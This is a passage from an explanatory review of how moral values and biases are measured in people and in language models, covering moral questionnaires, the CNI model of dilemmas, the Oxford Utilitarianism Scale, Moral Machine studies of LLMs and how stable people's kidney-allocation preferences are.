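For sexism, each model wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men of different ages and occupations, and the researchers counted words stereotypically associated with each sex, such as "ambitious" and "warm". For racism, each model recommended neighbourhoods in ten large American cities to white and Black users who were otherwise identical. The score was the difference in prosperity between the neighbourhoods recommended to the two groups. For morality, each model gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the relevant moral foundation.

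If the tests were valid, models with higher test scores should also have scored higher on the tasks. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models that behaved with more bias tended to have lower bias scores on the tests. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with phrases like "warm and generous spirit". The correlation for each of the five moral foundations was negative or weakly positive. The next table shows how often the advice favoured each foundation.

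| Foundation | Dilemmas | Average share of advice favouring it | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 0.56 | 0.44–0.64 |
| Fairness | 43 | 0.65 | 0.59–0.71 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 0.37 | 0.32–0.46 |
| Authority | 60 | 0.28 | 0.23–0.34 |
| Purity | 44 | 0.51 | 0.39–0.57 |

The models gave quite similar advice, which makes it harder to rank them. Random variation between the five runs accounts for about a quarter of the differences between models in fairness and loyalty. By the attenuation formula, that much noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.6 to about 0.5, so it can't explain why the observed correlations were so low.

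Jung and colleagues suggest two explanations. A blunt statement about women may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. Models may also answer differently when they choose a number on a scale than when they write freely, as they do in normal use.

The tasks themselves may also be flawed. The list of "communal" words, which the researchers treat as stereotypically female, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Because "her" is the female equivalent of both "him" and "his", two letters that differed only in their pronouns could still register as sexist. In the housing task, the gap grew steadily with size among the Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.86 in the smallest to 3.21 in the largest. Larger models may be more biased, but they also have more information about which neighbourhoods are rich and which are Black. A model without any information about Chicago would choose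 at random and appear unprejudiced. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had a gap of 0.01.

The scoring of the moral dilemmas is debatable. One dilemma is whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager, and silence is scored as *disloyal*. That makes sense if loyalty is owed to the company, but many people would say it is owed to the colleague. The MFQ itself has an item about standing by family members who have done wrong, which is closer to the second view. A model that was consistently loyal to the people around it would score high on loyalty in the MFQ and low in this dilemma.

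These flaws mean the study can't show that the questionnaires are worthless, since even a good test will fail to predict a badly measured outcome. But an auditor who wants to use the MFQ needs evidence that it predicts behaviour, and this study provides none. The result may not apply to every self-report instrument, because some surveys of risk attitudes have predicted models' choices better.

### Why validation on people does not carry over

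In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues tested directly whether a questionnaire works the same way in models as in people. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality test that just over a million people had taken online. Because the test has reverse-keyed items, they could calculate an "agree bias":

agree bias = average score on forward items − average score on reversed items after recoding

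A consistent respondent, such as one who agrees with "I am an extravert" and disagrees with "I am an introvert", scores close to zero, and someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. People averaged about zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 per cent of people, and the other two models scored 1.5.

If the habit of agreeing raises every answer equally, an agree bias of 1.5 adds 0.75 points to each answer. The MFQ-2 has no reversed items to offset this, so all six foundation scores would be 0.75 points too high, about half the average gap between Egypt's and Japan's scores.

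The team also checked whether the items grouped together as they do in people. They had each model fill in the Big Five Inventory-2 a hundred times, each time playing a different briefly described character, such as someone who loves to hike. People's answers fall into five groups, one for each trait. No model reproduced these groups under any of the arrangements the researchers tried, so the questionnaire lacked even configural invariance between people and models. This finding doesn't cover moral questionnaires or models newer than 2023, but it is a reason to run the same check on them.

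Lin attributes part of the problem to training. Developers commonly reward a model for responses that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer agreeable and respectable ones. Reverse-keyed items can correct for a model's tendency to agree with everything, which raises all scores, but not for its tendency to give the respectable answer, which raises care scores and lowers sexism scores. If a model gives nearly the highest rating to every admirable statement, the items can even seem to measure one strong general trait.

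Another problem is that well-known questionnaires appear in training data. Jung and colleagues partly controlled for this, because their rephrased items could not have been in the data. But a model may still recognise a close paraphrase of a famous item. People also changed many of their answers when the items were rephrased, so a drop in consistency does not by itself show that the model had memorised the originals.

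### One test-taker or a population

Analyzing how items group together requires many test-takers, and researchers disagree about what counts as a test-taker. Jung and colleagues treat each model as an individual, which gave them a sample of only 17, so they did not attempt factor analysis or calculate Cronbach's alpha. Others run a single model many times and treat each run as a different person.

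Repeated runs of one model differ only by chance. If the model has a disposition, every run shares it, so the variance of true scores is zero. Reliability, the share of score variance that comes from true scores, is then also zero, however steady the answers are. When Sühr and colleagues analysed a hundred runs of GPT-4 for their 2026 position paper, they had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because each received the same answer in every run, and an item that never varies can't correlate with anything.

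Treating runs as people also makes results look too precise. Lin describes a researcher who collects 1,000 answers from one model and analyses them as 1,000 participants. The standard error of the average would be about 32 times smaller than the spread of single answers. That precision applies only to this model's average answer to this prompt, and a small change of wording could shift that average by far more than the margin of error.

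Giving the model a different character to play on each run creates real variation, but the results may depend on which characters the researcher chooses. Treating models as individuals raises a similar problem, because nobody has worked out what a representative sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals.

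### Models asked to answer as citizens of nineteen countries

A developer might hope to avoid having to determine a model's own values by asking it to imitate a population. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) used the MFQ-2 to test how well models do this. He prompted six openly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to answer as someone from each of the 19 nations that Atari and colleagues had surveyed. He collected 50 sets of answers per model and country and compared them with the human averages.

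Münker concludes that the models flatten moral differences between countries and represent Western countries better than others. His detailed results only partly support this. Mistral 7B did flatten the differences, as its answers differed significantly between countries on just 2 of the 36 items. But three of the other models, Mistral 123B and both versions of Qwen 2.5, changed their answers on 32 to 34 items depending on the nationality they were given. It remains uncertain whether these changes brought their answers closer to those of real Egyptians or Japanese.

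The distances he reports can't settle this, because some are impossible. Answers run from 1 to 5, so two averages can differ by at most 4 points, yet he gives the distance between Mistral 7B and Egyptian respondents as 4.79. For Japan, the human averages lie between 2.27 and 3.14, so even a model that answered 5 to everything would have a distance of less than 3, yet he gives 4.34 for Llama 3.3 70B. Either the distances use a different scale from the one described or the data contain errors.

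If the ranking of countries is still roughly right, it doesn't show a simple Western advantage. Averaged over the six models, South Africa was the closest match, Ireland was one of the worst, and Japan was the furthest away by a wide margin. Münker suggests that models have particular trouble with East Asian morality, but agreement bias could produce the same result. A model that tends to agree with everything will be close to high-scoring countries and far from low-scoring ones like Japan. Consistent with this, Mistral 123B was about eight times as far from Japan as from Egypt.

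### The case for adapting the questionnaires

The strongest evidence that human tests can work on models comes from personality research. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (first released in 2023 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave models existing personality questionnaires but added varied descriptions of characters to the prompts. This gave them a sample of simulated people whose scores could be correlated. According to Jung and colleagues' summary, reliability and validity were high for 8 of 18 models.

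Larger models and those trained to follow instructions did better than the rest. The researchers did not use standard factor analysis as a main check, partly because the variation created by prompts was not random enough to stand in for differences between individuals. In a supplementary analysis of the 13 models whose answers were sufficiently correlated, the larger and instruction-trained ones again did better. If this trend continues, some of the failures found in small or old models may disappear.

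These results are compatible with those of Jung and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. If a model told to play a shy character gives shy answers on two questionnaires, the scores measure how well it sustains the role. This is useful to a developer who wants an assistant to keep to an assigned character. Jung and colleagues tested models without added characters, which better suits an auditor who wants to know what a model does when nobody has assigned it one.

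Even when a model is assigned a character, its scores predict some behaviours better than others. Lin's review reports that the scores match the profile in the prompt and correlate to varying degrees with how readers judge the personality in the model's stories. They mostly correlate weakly with how users perceive the model while working with it on a task. Serapio-García and colleagues, whose evidence is favourable, also hoped that later researchers would develop tests made for language models.

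### Testing whether a model responds to the right reasons

Some researchers would replace the questionnaire score with a measure of moral competence. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. It argues that competence is a better guide to how a model will behave in future, since a model that reaches the right answer for irrelevant reasons may fail when those reasons no longer lead to it.

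They identify three obstacles to measuring it. A model may imitate moral reasoning it has read without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations whose importance changes with context. And moral standards differ between cultures, while the same model serves users worldwide.

To address the facsimile problem, they propose writing new cases that can't be in the training data and that penalise a model for guessing what the questioner wants to hear. To address the problem of context, they propose changing one detail of a case at a time. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, gives the example of lying to one's spouse. A competent model should change its verdict if the lie protects a surprise party, which makes it more acceptable, but not if the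 lie is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

The test has to include both changes that should affect the model's judgment and changes that shouldn't. A model that condemns every lie would be consistent across days of the week, but it would wrongly condemn a lie told to keep a surprise party secret. One that reacts to every new detail might judge that lie correctly but also excuse another because it was told on a Tuesday. The checks by Jung and colleagues cover only changes that should make no difference, so a model could pass them all by ignoring the content of the questions.

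This approach would depart from most current practice. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models. The great majority used ready-made scenarios that draw attention to the morally important facts, so they couldn't test whether a model would notice those facts in a long email or a set of medical notes. The papers also focused more on verdicts than on the quality of the reasoning.

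Someone still has to decide which details are morally relevant, and cultures differ on this too. A son's haircut soon after his father's death is morally irrelevant to most Westerners but not to many Brahmins. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) uses ethicists as the standard to score how models identify and weigh the relevant features of a case, so the result depends on which ethicists take part. Haas and colleagues say that a global effort to develop separate tests for different cultures may be necessary.

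*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by not grading answers as right or wrong. It checks only whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that should not matter morally. The cases have to cover the concerns listed by moral foundations theory and a range of social settings, from close relationships to distant ones. The theory is easier to defend as a guide to choosing cases than as the basis of a score, because a varied set of cases about loyalty and purity is useful even if no questionnaire can measure how loyal a model is. However, a model with stable but terrible moral views could do well. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) accepts a similar limit, proposing to check the structure of a model's moral judgements before anyone decides which values it should have.

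## Trolley dilemmas, utilitarianism scales and the Moral Machine

In moral questionnaires, people mostly rate general statements. Researchers in another tradition of moral psychology describe a specific case and ask what should happen. The usual case is a sacrificial dilemma, in which someone can save several people only by harming or killing another. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, pulling a lever diverts it to a side track, where it kills one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call choosing to sacrifice the one person "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. They call refusing "deontological", after theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.

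A single answer can't support either label. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that someone who refuses to push the man may be following a rule against killing, may care little about the number of lives, or may simply dislike intervening. In both trolley cases the sacrifice requires action and the rule requires doing nothing, so all three motives lead to the same answer. Agreeing to push is also ambiguous. People who score high on psychopathy make more "utilitarian" choices than others, but they probably don't care more about the greater good. Researchers still run studies with this design. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* (2026) acknowledges that its trolley-type scenarios can't separate respect for norms from a preference for inaction.

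### Four versions of one dilemma

The CNI model, which Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each dilemma has four versions, which vary whether a norm forbids or demands action and whether acting would do more good than harm. In one dilemma, the respondent runs a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, a norm forbids giving the only drug that would stop the virus from spreading, because it would kill the student. In the other two, a norm demands sending the student home for treatment, because she will otherwise die, but this could spread the virus. In each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one version and only gives them stomach cramps in the other.

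The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the respondent answers according to the consequences. If not, the respondent follows the norm with probability N. If the respondent does neither, they do nothing with probability I and act with probability 1 − I. In the table, *a* stands for (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), the probability of reaching the last step and acting. Anna and Ben are imaginary respondents who have answered many dilemmas of each type.

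| Choice | Threat to others | Greater good favours | Norm favours | Probability of acting | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal drug | Death | Acting | Not acting | C + *a* | 40% | 40% |
| Give the fatal drug | Cramps | Not acting | Not acting | *a* | 20% | 40% |
| Send the student home | Cramps | Acting | Acting | C + (1 − C)N + *a* | 80% | 40% |
| Send the student home | Death | Not acting | Acting | (1 − C)N + *a* | 60% | 40% |

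Anna acts 20 percentage points more often when the benefits outweigh the costs, so her C is 0.2. She acts 40 points more often when the norm demands action than when it forbids it. The norm can determine her answer only in the 80% of cases where the consequences don't, so her N is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. When neither determines her answer, she acts half the time, so her I is 0.5. Ben's answers don't depend on the story, so his C and N are zero, and his I is 0.6. A study that used only the first row, which has the structure of a trolley problem, would give Anna and Ben the same score.

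Real answers never fit the equations exactly, so software estimates the values that fit best. The original set has 24 dilemmas, six in each version, and a later set has 48. With six answers per version, changing one answer moves a percentage in the table by 17 points, so individual scores are coarse.

The model has changed how psychologists interpret some older results. In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer gave 486 people 40 such dilemmas. People who scored higher on psychopathy tended to be less influenced by norms (N, correlation −0.67) and by the number of lives at stake (C, correlation −0.44), though a trolley study would have classified many of them as utilitarians.

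Scores also depend on what the question asks. In the studies that Gawronski and Ng combined, people were less sensitive to norms and more inclined to do nothing when asked "would you do it?" than when asked "is it acceptable?" The differences are modest, equivalent to correlations of about 0.15 and 0.22. They still matter to anyone who plans to tune an AI agent on people's judgements of what is acceptable, because the agent has to act.

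Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin have criticised the design because the versions differ in more ways than the model allows for. In some dilemmas, following the norm means overruling a colleague or superior, which may cause resentment, weaken authority or break a rule. The norm to step in may then be weaker than the norm against killing, and the consequences may also differ. But the model uses one N for both norms and one C for all four versions.

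To test this assumption, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer let people skip dilemmas they were undecided about, which gave them enough information to estimate the values separately. N was 0.16 higher where the norm demanded action, the opposite of what the critics' argument suggests. C was 0.10 to 0.14 lower in the version where the norm demanded action and the costs outweighed the benefits than in the other three. A single C or N therefore combines unequal values. The scores still showed the familiar correlations with psychopathy and gender, so they may be better for ranking people than for setting an exact target.

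### Accepting harm and caring impartially

A utilitarian must be willing to sacrifice one person for five, and must also give a stranger's welfare as much weight as their own or their family's. Guy Kahane and colleagues argue in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018) that sacrificial dilemmas leave out the second requirement. Respondents give up nothing by saving five strangers instead of one, and they don't have to treat strangers like friends. The objection also applies to the C score, because C is about numbers of lives among people to whom the respondent usually has no ties.

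Their alternative, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, has nine statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Five measure impartial beneficence, including the statements that people are morally required to sacrifice a leg to save someone's life in an emergency and that they should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one. The other four measure instrumental harm, which means accepting harm as a means to a better result. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* prints all four, including one that permits torturing an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

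The two halves are not consistently associated. Earlier research by Kahane and colleagues found that people who accepted sacrifices in dilemmas were no more willing than others to give money to poor countries, and in some comparisons less willing. An overall "utilitarian" score can therefore hide opposite profiles. Someone who would give away a kidney but never torture anyone could get the same total as someone who accepts torture and gives nothing to charity. A developer who wanted an assistant to care about everyone's welfare would not want to make it more willing to harm people as well.

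Researchers have checked the structure of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in more than a dozen languages, and in some the items did not form the expected two groups. One German version failed even configural invariance. Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025) produced another in *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, and the two-factor model fitted 378 people's answers well. Agreement with impartial beneficence was lower in a second sample after the pandemic, but the two samples contained different people, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The researchers also followed 39 people and found their scores stable, but that sample is too small to establish how stable they are.

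### The same dilemma a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave six sacrificial dilemmas to 288 people, nearly all British, and repeated them six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the agent should make the sacrifice. The correlation between the two ratings averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74.

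Correlations do not show how often people reversed their verdict. Depending on the dilemma, between 8 and 20% of participants switched between "should" and "should not", and 54% did so on at least one of the six. The average reversal covered 3.6 points of the scale, so these were not small shifts around the midpoint. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that a study which classifies people by a single dilemma would classify about one in seven differently a week later, and they consider that error unacceptable.

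Few of the changes seem to have come from further thought. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, those who had changed their answer before were more likely to change it again. If they had found a good reason the first time, the new answer should have lasted. Fewer than one in five changes came from participants who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues found similar instability in repeated choices between kidney patients.

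Scores that combine many dilemmas are more stable. Luke and Gawronski gave the CNI dilemmas to a group of Americans twice, a month apart. The test-retest correlation was 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I. The low correlation for I could reflect unreliable measurement rather than real change in people's reluctance to act. Its internal consistency was 0.53 on the first occasion and 0.37 on the second, so by the attenuation formula even a perfectly stable preference would correlate at only about 0.44. This estimate is rough, since the same formula gives a ceiling of 0.71 for C, below the observed 0.81. Internal consistency probably understates the reliability of these scores, perhaps because people react to particular stories in similar ways each time.

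### Hypothetical mice and real ones

A score can be stable and still fail to predict what people do. Dries Bostyn and colleagues tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Participants who had already answered a set of sacrificial dilemmas faced two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They were told that the five mice would get a painful electric shock unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The shock was fake. Participants' answers to the dilemmas did not predict who would press the button. Of those who faced the cages, 84% pressed it, while 66% of a separate group that only imagined the situation said they would.

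The experiment is evidence against using dilemma scores to predict behavior, but it isn't decisive because it observed each person only once. Attitudes to mice may also be a poor predictor of attitudes to killing people.

Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, studied whether moral judgements depend on the role of the person who has to act. The effect of the role reversed when they moved the structure of a trolley problem into a more familiar setting, so a developer can't assume that preferences about trolleys carry over to hospital triage or content moderation.

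### What holds in 45 countries

Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) gave trolley dilemmas to people in 45 countries on every inhabited continent. In all 45, people were more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas in ten languages for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, and the three ranked in the same order in every country. The strength of the preferences varied considerably. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, acceptance of sacrifice was lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones.

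The ranking of the dilemmas is better evidence than the levels of acceptance. If people in one country tend to answer every dilemma cautiously, that tendency largely cancels out when researchers compare the country's answers on the switch and the footbridge, but not when they compare acceptance of the switch between countries. Comparing countries this way requires something like scalar invariance, as comparing national averages on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire does.

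Lower acceptance in the East could also reflect any of the three motives in the CNI model. Gawronski and Ng review two studies in which Japanese respondents had a stronger preference for inaction than Americans. Only one of the studies found the Japanese less sensitive to consequences, and the results for norms also differed. Japanese refusals may therefore come partly from a reluctance to intervene rather than from less concern for the greater number. Chinese students resembled the Americans in their preference for inaction, which makes a general "Eastern" explanation doubtful. These were small comparisons of students and online workers, so they can't settle the question for whole countries.

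### Forty million decisions about cars

The Moral Machine is a website, built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that turned the trolley problem into a game about self-driving cars. A car's brakes have failed, and the user decides whom it kills. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that each user sees 13 randomly generated scenarios, each with two possible outcomes. According to *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), the project collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results as *The Moral Machine experiment* in 2018.

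The scenarios vary nine attributes. Six describe the potential victims: their number, species (people or pets), age, sex, fitness and social status. The others are whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve. Because the attributes vary at random, the researchers can estimate the weight of each one without assuming how users combine them. For age, they take the share of cases in which users spared the young and subtract the share in which they spared the old. This difference is called the average marginal component effect. Over many scenarios, the effects of the other attributes cancel. A weight of 0 means that age made no difference, and a weight of 1 means that users always spared the young.

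For people worldwide, the weight of age is about 0.5. In a direct choice between young and old, this corresponds to sparing the young 75% of the time. Very different populations could produce it:

- Everyone leans towards the young and spares them three times out of four.
- Three quarters of people always spare the young and one quarter always spare the old.
- Half of people always spare the young, and the other half think age should not count and choose at random.

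A car programmed with a weight of 0.5 would treat these populations identically, even though half the people in the last one object to considering age at all.

Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their nine weights and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster is largely Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for people over pets was weaker in the Southern one. The clusters are a useful summary, but the method sorts countries into groups even when they differ only by degrees, so the result doesn't give manufacturers three separate moral systems to install by region.

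The Moral Machine's users chose to take part, and most were young, male and university-educated. Forty million decisions make the random error tiny, but they don't make the sample representative. If internet users in one country are richer and younger relative to the population than those in another, part of the measured difference between the countries comes from who took part. The data are also a poor basis for matching a car's choices to its owner's values, since 13 choices are too few to estimate nine weights precisely for one person.

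### When equal treatment is an option

A more basic objection is that the website forced users to favor one group over the other, so it could not record the view that a car should ignore the difference between them. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating both groups equally, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), most people preferred it for attributes such as age and sex.

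Awad and colleagues published a reply to the criticism. The best argument for a forced choice is that it can reveal a tendency people would rather not admit. Someone who ticks "treat everyone equally" because it sounds fair may still save the child every time. Forced choices also don't create a preference out of indifference, because users who don't care about age will choose inconsistently, which pulls the estimated weight of age towards zero.

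This defence works if the aim is to describe which way people lean when they have to choose, but it is much weaker as support for a policy. A person can lean towards saving the child and still believe that a manufacturer should not rank lives by age. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took that position in 2017 and ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age and sex. Copying the weights into a car would replace people's considered view of the rule with their reactions to a game that didn't let them express that view. If researchers read the weights as support for discrimination, the forced choice becomes a measurement artifact, because the format excluded the answer that most people prefer.

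### Language models at the wheel

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave written versions of these scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared the human preference for people over pets and for saving more lives, but their preferences were more extreme. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models, with up to 50,000 scenarios each. The table shows their approximate weights for GPT-4.

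| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Takemoto suggests that models may make more uncompromising decisions than people, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The human weights average over millions of people who disagree with each other, while GPT-4 is a single respondent. A person who always saves humans before pets would have a weight of 1, and many such people presumably used the website. To find out whether GPT-4 is unusually rigid, researchers would have to compare it with individuals who each answered many scenarios.

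Among open-weight models, larger ones came closer to the human averages. Updates had no consistent effect. GPT-4 hardly changed between versions, but one update moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from strongly favouring passengers (−0.7) to strongly favouring pedestrians (0.7). A change that large would matter a great deal if it reflected a change in values.

The reversal may instead reflect a fault in the test. Oh and Demberg found that the program that generated Takemoto's scenarios did not balance the two options. The option labelled "Case 1" favoured the old in 6,385 scenarios and the young in 2,071, so a model that tended to pick "Case 1" would seem to favour the old. The program always assigned passengers to one label and pedestrians to the other. bin Ahmad and Takemoto followed the earlier method. If they also kept the same generator, an update that only changed which label Gemini preferred would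 produce the reversal they report.

Oh and Demberg first repeated the original test on Llama 2 and got nearly identical weights. When they relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose "(B)" in almost every valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. When they corrected the generator so that each attribute appeared equally often under both labels, some apparent preferences disappeared. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" in 99% of scenarios, regardless of who would die.

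Balancing removes the false preference from the average but doesn't make individual answers consistent, so the researchers tried 16 formats that varied the labels, order, separators and punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this part of the study, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of scenarios. Turning "Respond with one word only" into a question changed 11% of its answers, about the same share as people reverse over a week. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.6. Swapping the two labels while leaving the descriptions in place changed 37%, which is harder to explain by chance.

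Answers were much less consistent for some attributes than for others. Oh and Demberg took pairs of cases that differed in only one attribute, compared a model's answers across three formats at a time, and counted a case as flipped unless all three answers agreed. A model that guessed would flip on 75% of cases. Averaged over the changes in format, Llama 3.1 70B flipped on 16% of cases when the choice was between people and pets, and on 22% when it was between more and fewer lives. It flipped on 70% when the choice was between males and females, which is close to the rate for guessing.

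Oh and Demberg take the overall inconsistency as a sign that the models can't reason morally about such dilemmas. But a respondent who thinks sex shouldn't matter, and has to choose anyway, would also be expected to give near-random answers on sex. The flips on the number of lives are more troubling. Their rate rose from its average of 22% to 73% when the researchers swapped the labels, so even the model's clearest moral preferences depended on a conventional layout. The models did much better when one option killed people and the other spared everyone, which suggests they had understood the task.

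*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on the Oxford scale and found that most of them strongly endorsed impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm, a combination that matched neither the general public's views nor any standard moral theory. The models' tendency to give respectable answers could produce this pattern, but a tendency to agree with everything could not, because it would raise both scores. The choice of instrument matters in an audit because such a model might refuse the sacrifice in a trolley problem and look like an opponent of utilitarianism, but would look like a committed supporter on the kidney item.

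The newest models in the study of 52 date from late 2024, several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026, and newer models may be less sensitive to labels. Even stable answers to trolley problems would cover only a small part of morality. Lin cites studies built entirely on trolley variants as an example of sampling moral reasoning too narrowly. Good results on short, tidy cases also don't always carry over to messier ones. In experiments published in July 2026, Kilov and colleagues compared six leading models with non-experts and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the non-experts on standard short cases, but when the researchers hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them.

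## The same kidney-allocation questions asked ten times

Researchers who want an AI system to reflect people's moral views often ask them to choose between two actions, rather than between acting and doing nothing as in trolley problems. This method is called pairwise moral preference elicitation. Each person chooses from many pairs, and a statistical model infers how much weight they give to each consideration. A developer can then use the weights to make new decisions as that person would, or combine them across a population. Researchers have proposed this for self-driving cars, food donations and kidney transplants, but most of their surveys question each person only once. Boerstler and colleagues tested whether once is enough by asking the same people the same questions in up to ten sessions.

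### Sixty pairs of patients a session

Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Study One described each patient by decades of life gained, number of child dependents, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis and past serious crimes. Study Two used years of life gained, number of elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly hours of work after the transplant and obesity level.

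Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions, held five days a week for two weeks. A computer generated most pairs at random, but six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. Someone who completed Study Two therefore judged each of these six pairs 20 times. The researchers meant three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial. They swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

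For each pair of patients, stability is the share of occasions on which a person made their more frequent choice. The minimum is 50%, but someone who decided by coin flip 20 times would average about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. In Study Two, stability was 99.0 to 99.6% on the easy pairs and 85.8 to 87.9% on the controversial ones. Only 5 of 52 people were perfectly stable on all six. In Study One, only one pair really divided opinion, and stability on it was 90%.

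Someone who picks patient A with probability *p* gives two different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If everyone's stability were 86% (*p* = 0.86), a person's two answers would differ 24% of the time, not 14%. But many people never wavered and a few were close to an even split, which would lower the average to about 17 to 20% for a controversial pair, near the top of the range for trolley problems.

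The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and kept the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. Only 29 people in Study Two answered everything. A sample of 52 is enough to estimate average stability to within about four percentage points, so dropout is a bigger concern than sample size. If the more careful people stayed, true stability is lower than the study measured. The participants were also mostly American and, unlike doctors or kidney patients, had no stake in the outcome.

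### The Bradley-Terry model and close calls

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for such choices in 1952. It gives each option a score, and the chance of choosing an option depends on the difference between the two scores. Boerstler and colleagues calculated a patient's score as a weighted sum of features, which gives

log(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B) = sum of [weight × (A's value − B's value)]

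The table applies this to one of the controversial pairs. The weights belong to Clara, an imaginary participant who ignores work and obesity.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Clara's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weekly hours of work | 20 | 40 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
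| Obesity level | Underweight | Obese | – | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.2, so Clara chooses A 55% of the time. In one of the easy pairs, A gains 15 more years than B, has two more dependents and has waited two years longer. The sum is 3.5, so she chooses A 97% of the time. Clara's weights never change, but if she answers the controversial pair twice, her answers will differ about half the time.

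Real participants showed the same pattern. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and found that on controversial pairs, people's choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (correlation 0.43). Complexity alone doesn't explain the instability, since one easy pair differed on all five features and still produced 99% stability. Haste doesn't explain it either. On the pair in the table, people averaged 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it.

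The correlation is partly an artifact of the method, because the researchers estimated each person's weights from all their answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Wavering on a pair would pull its estimated score difference towards zero. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat. Its 404 participants still answered less consistently when a pair's scores were close.

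This is a problem for anyone modelling a person's moral judgments, because close calls are also the most informative. When one patient is better in every respect, choosing that patient reveals almost nothing about how someone weighs years of life against dependents. A personalised model is also most useful on controversial pairs, since nearly everybody agrees on the easy ones.

### A separate model for every session

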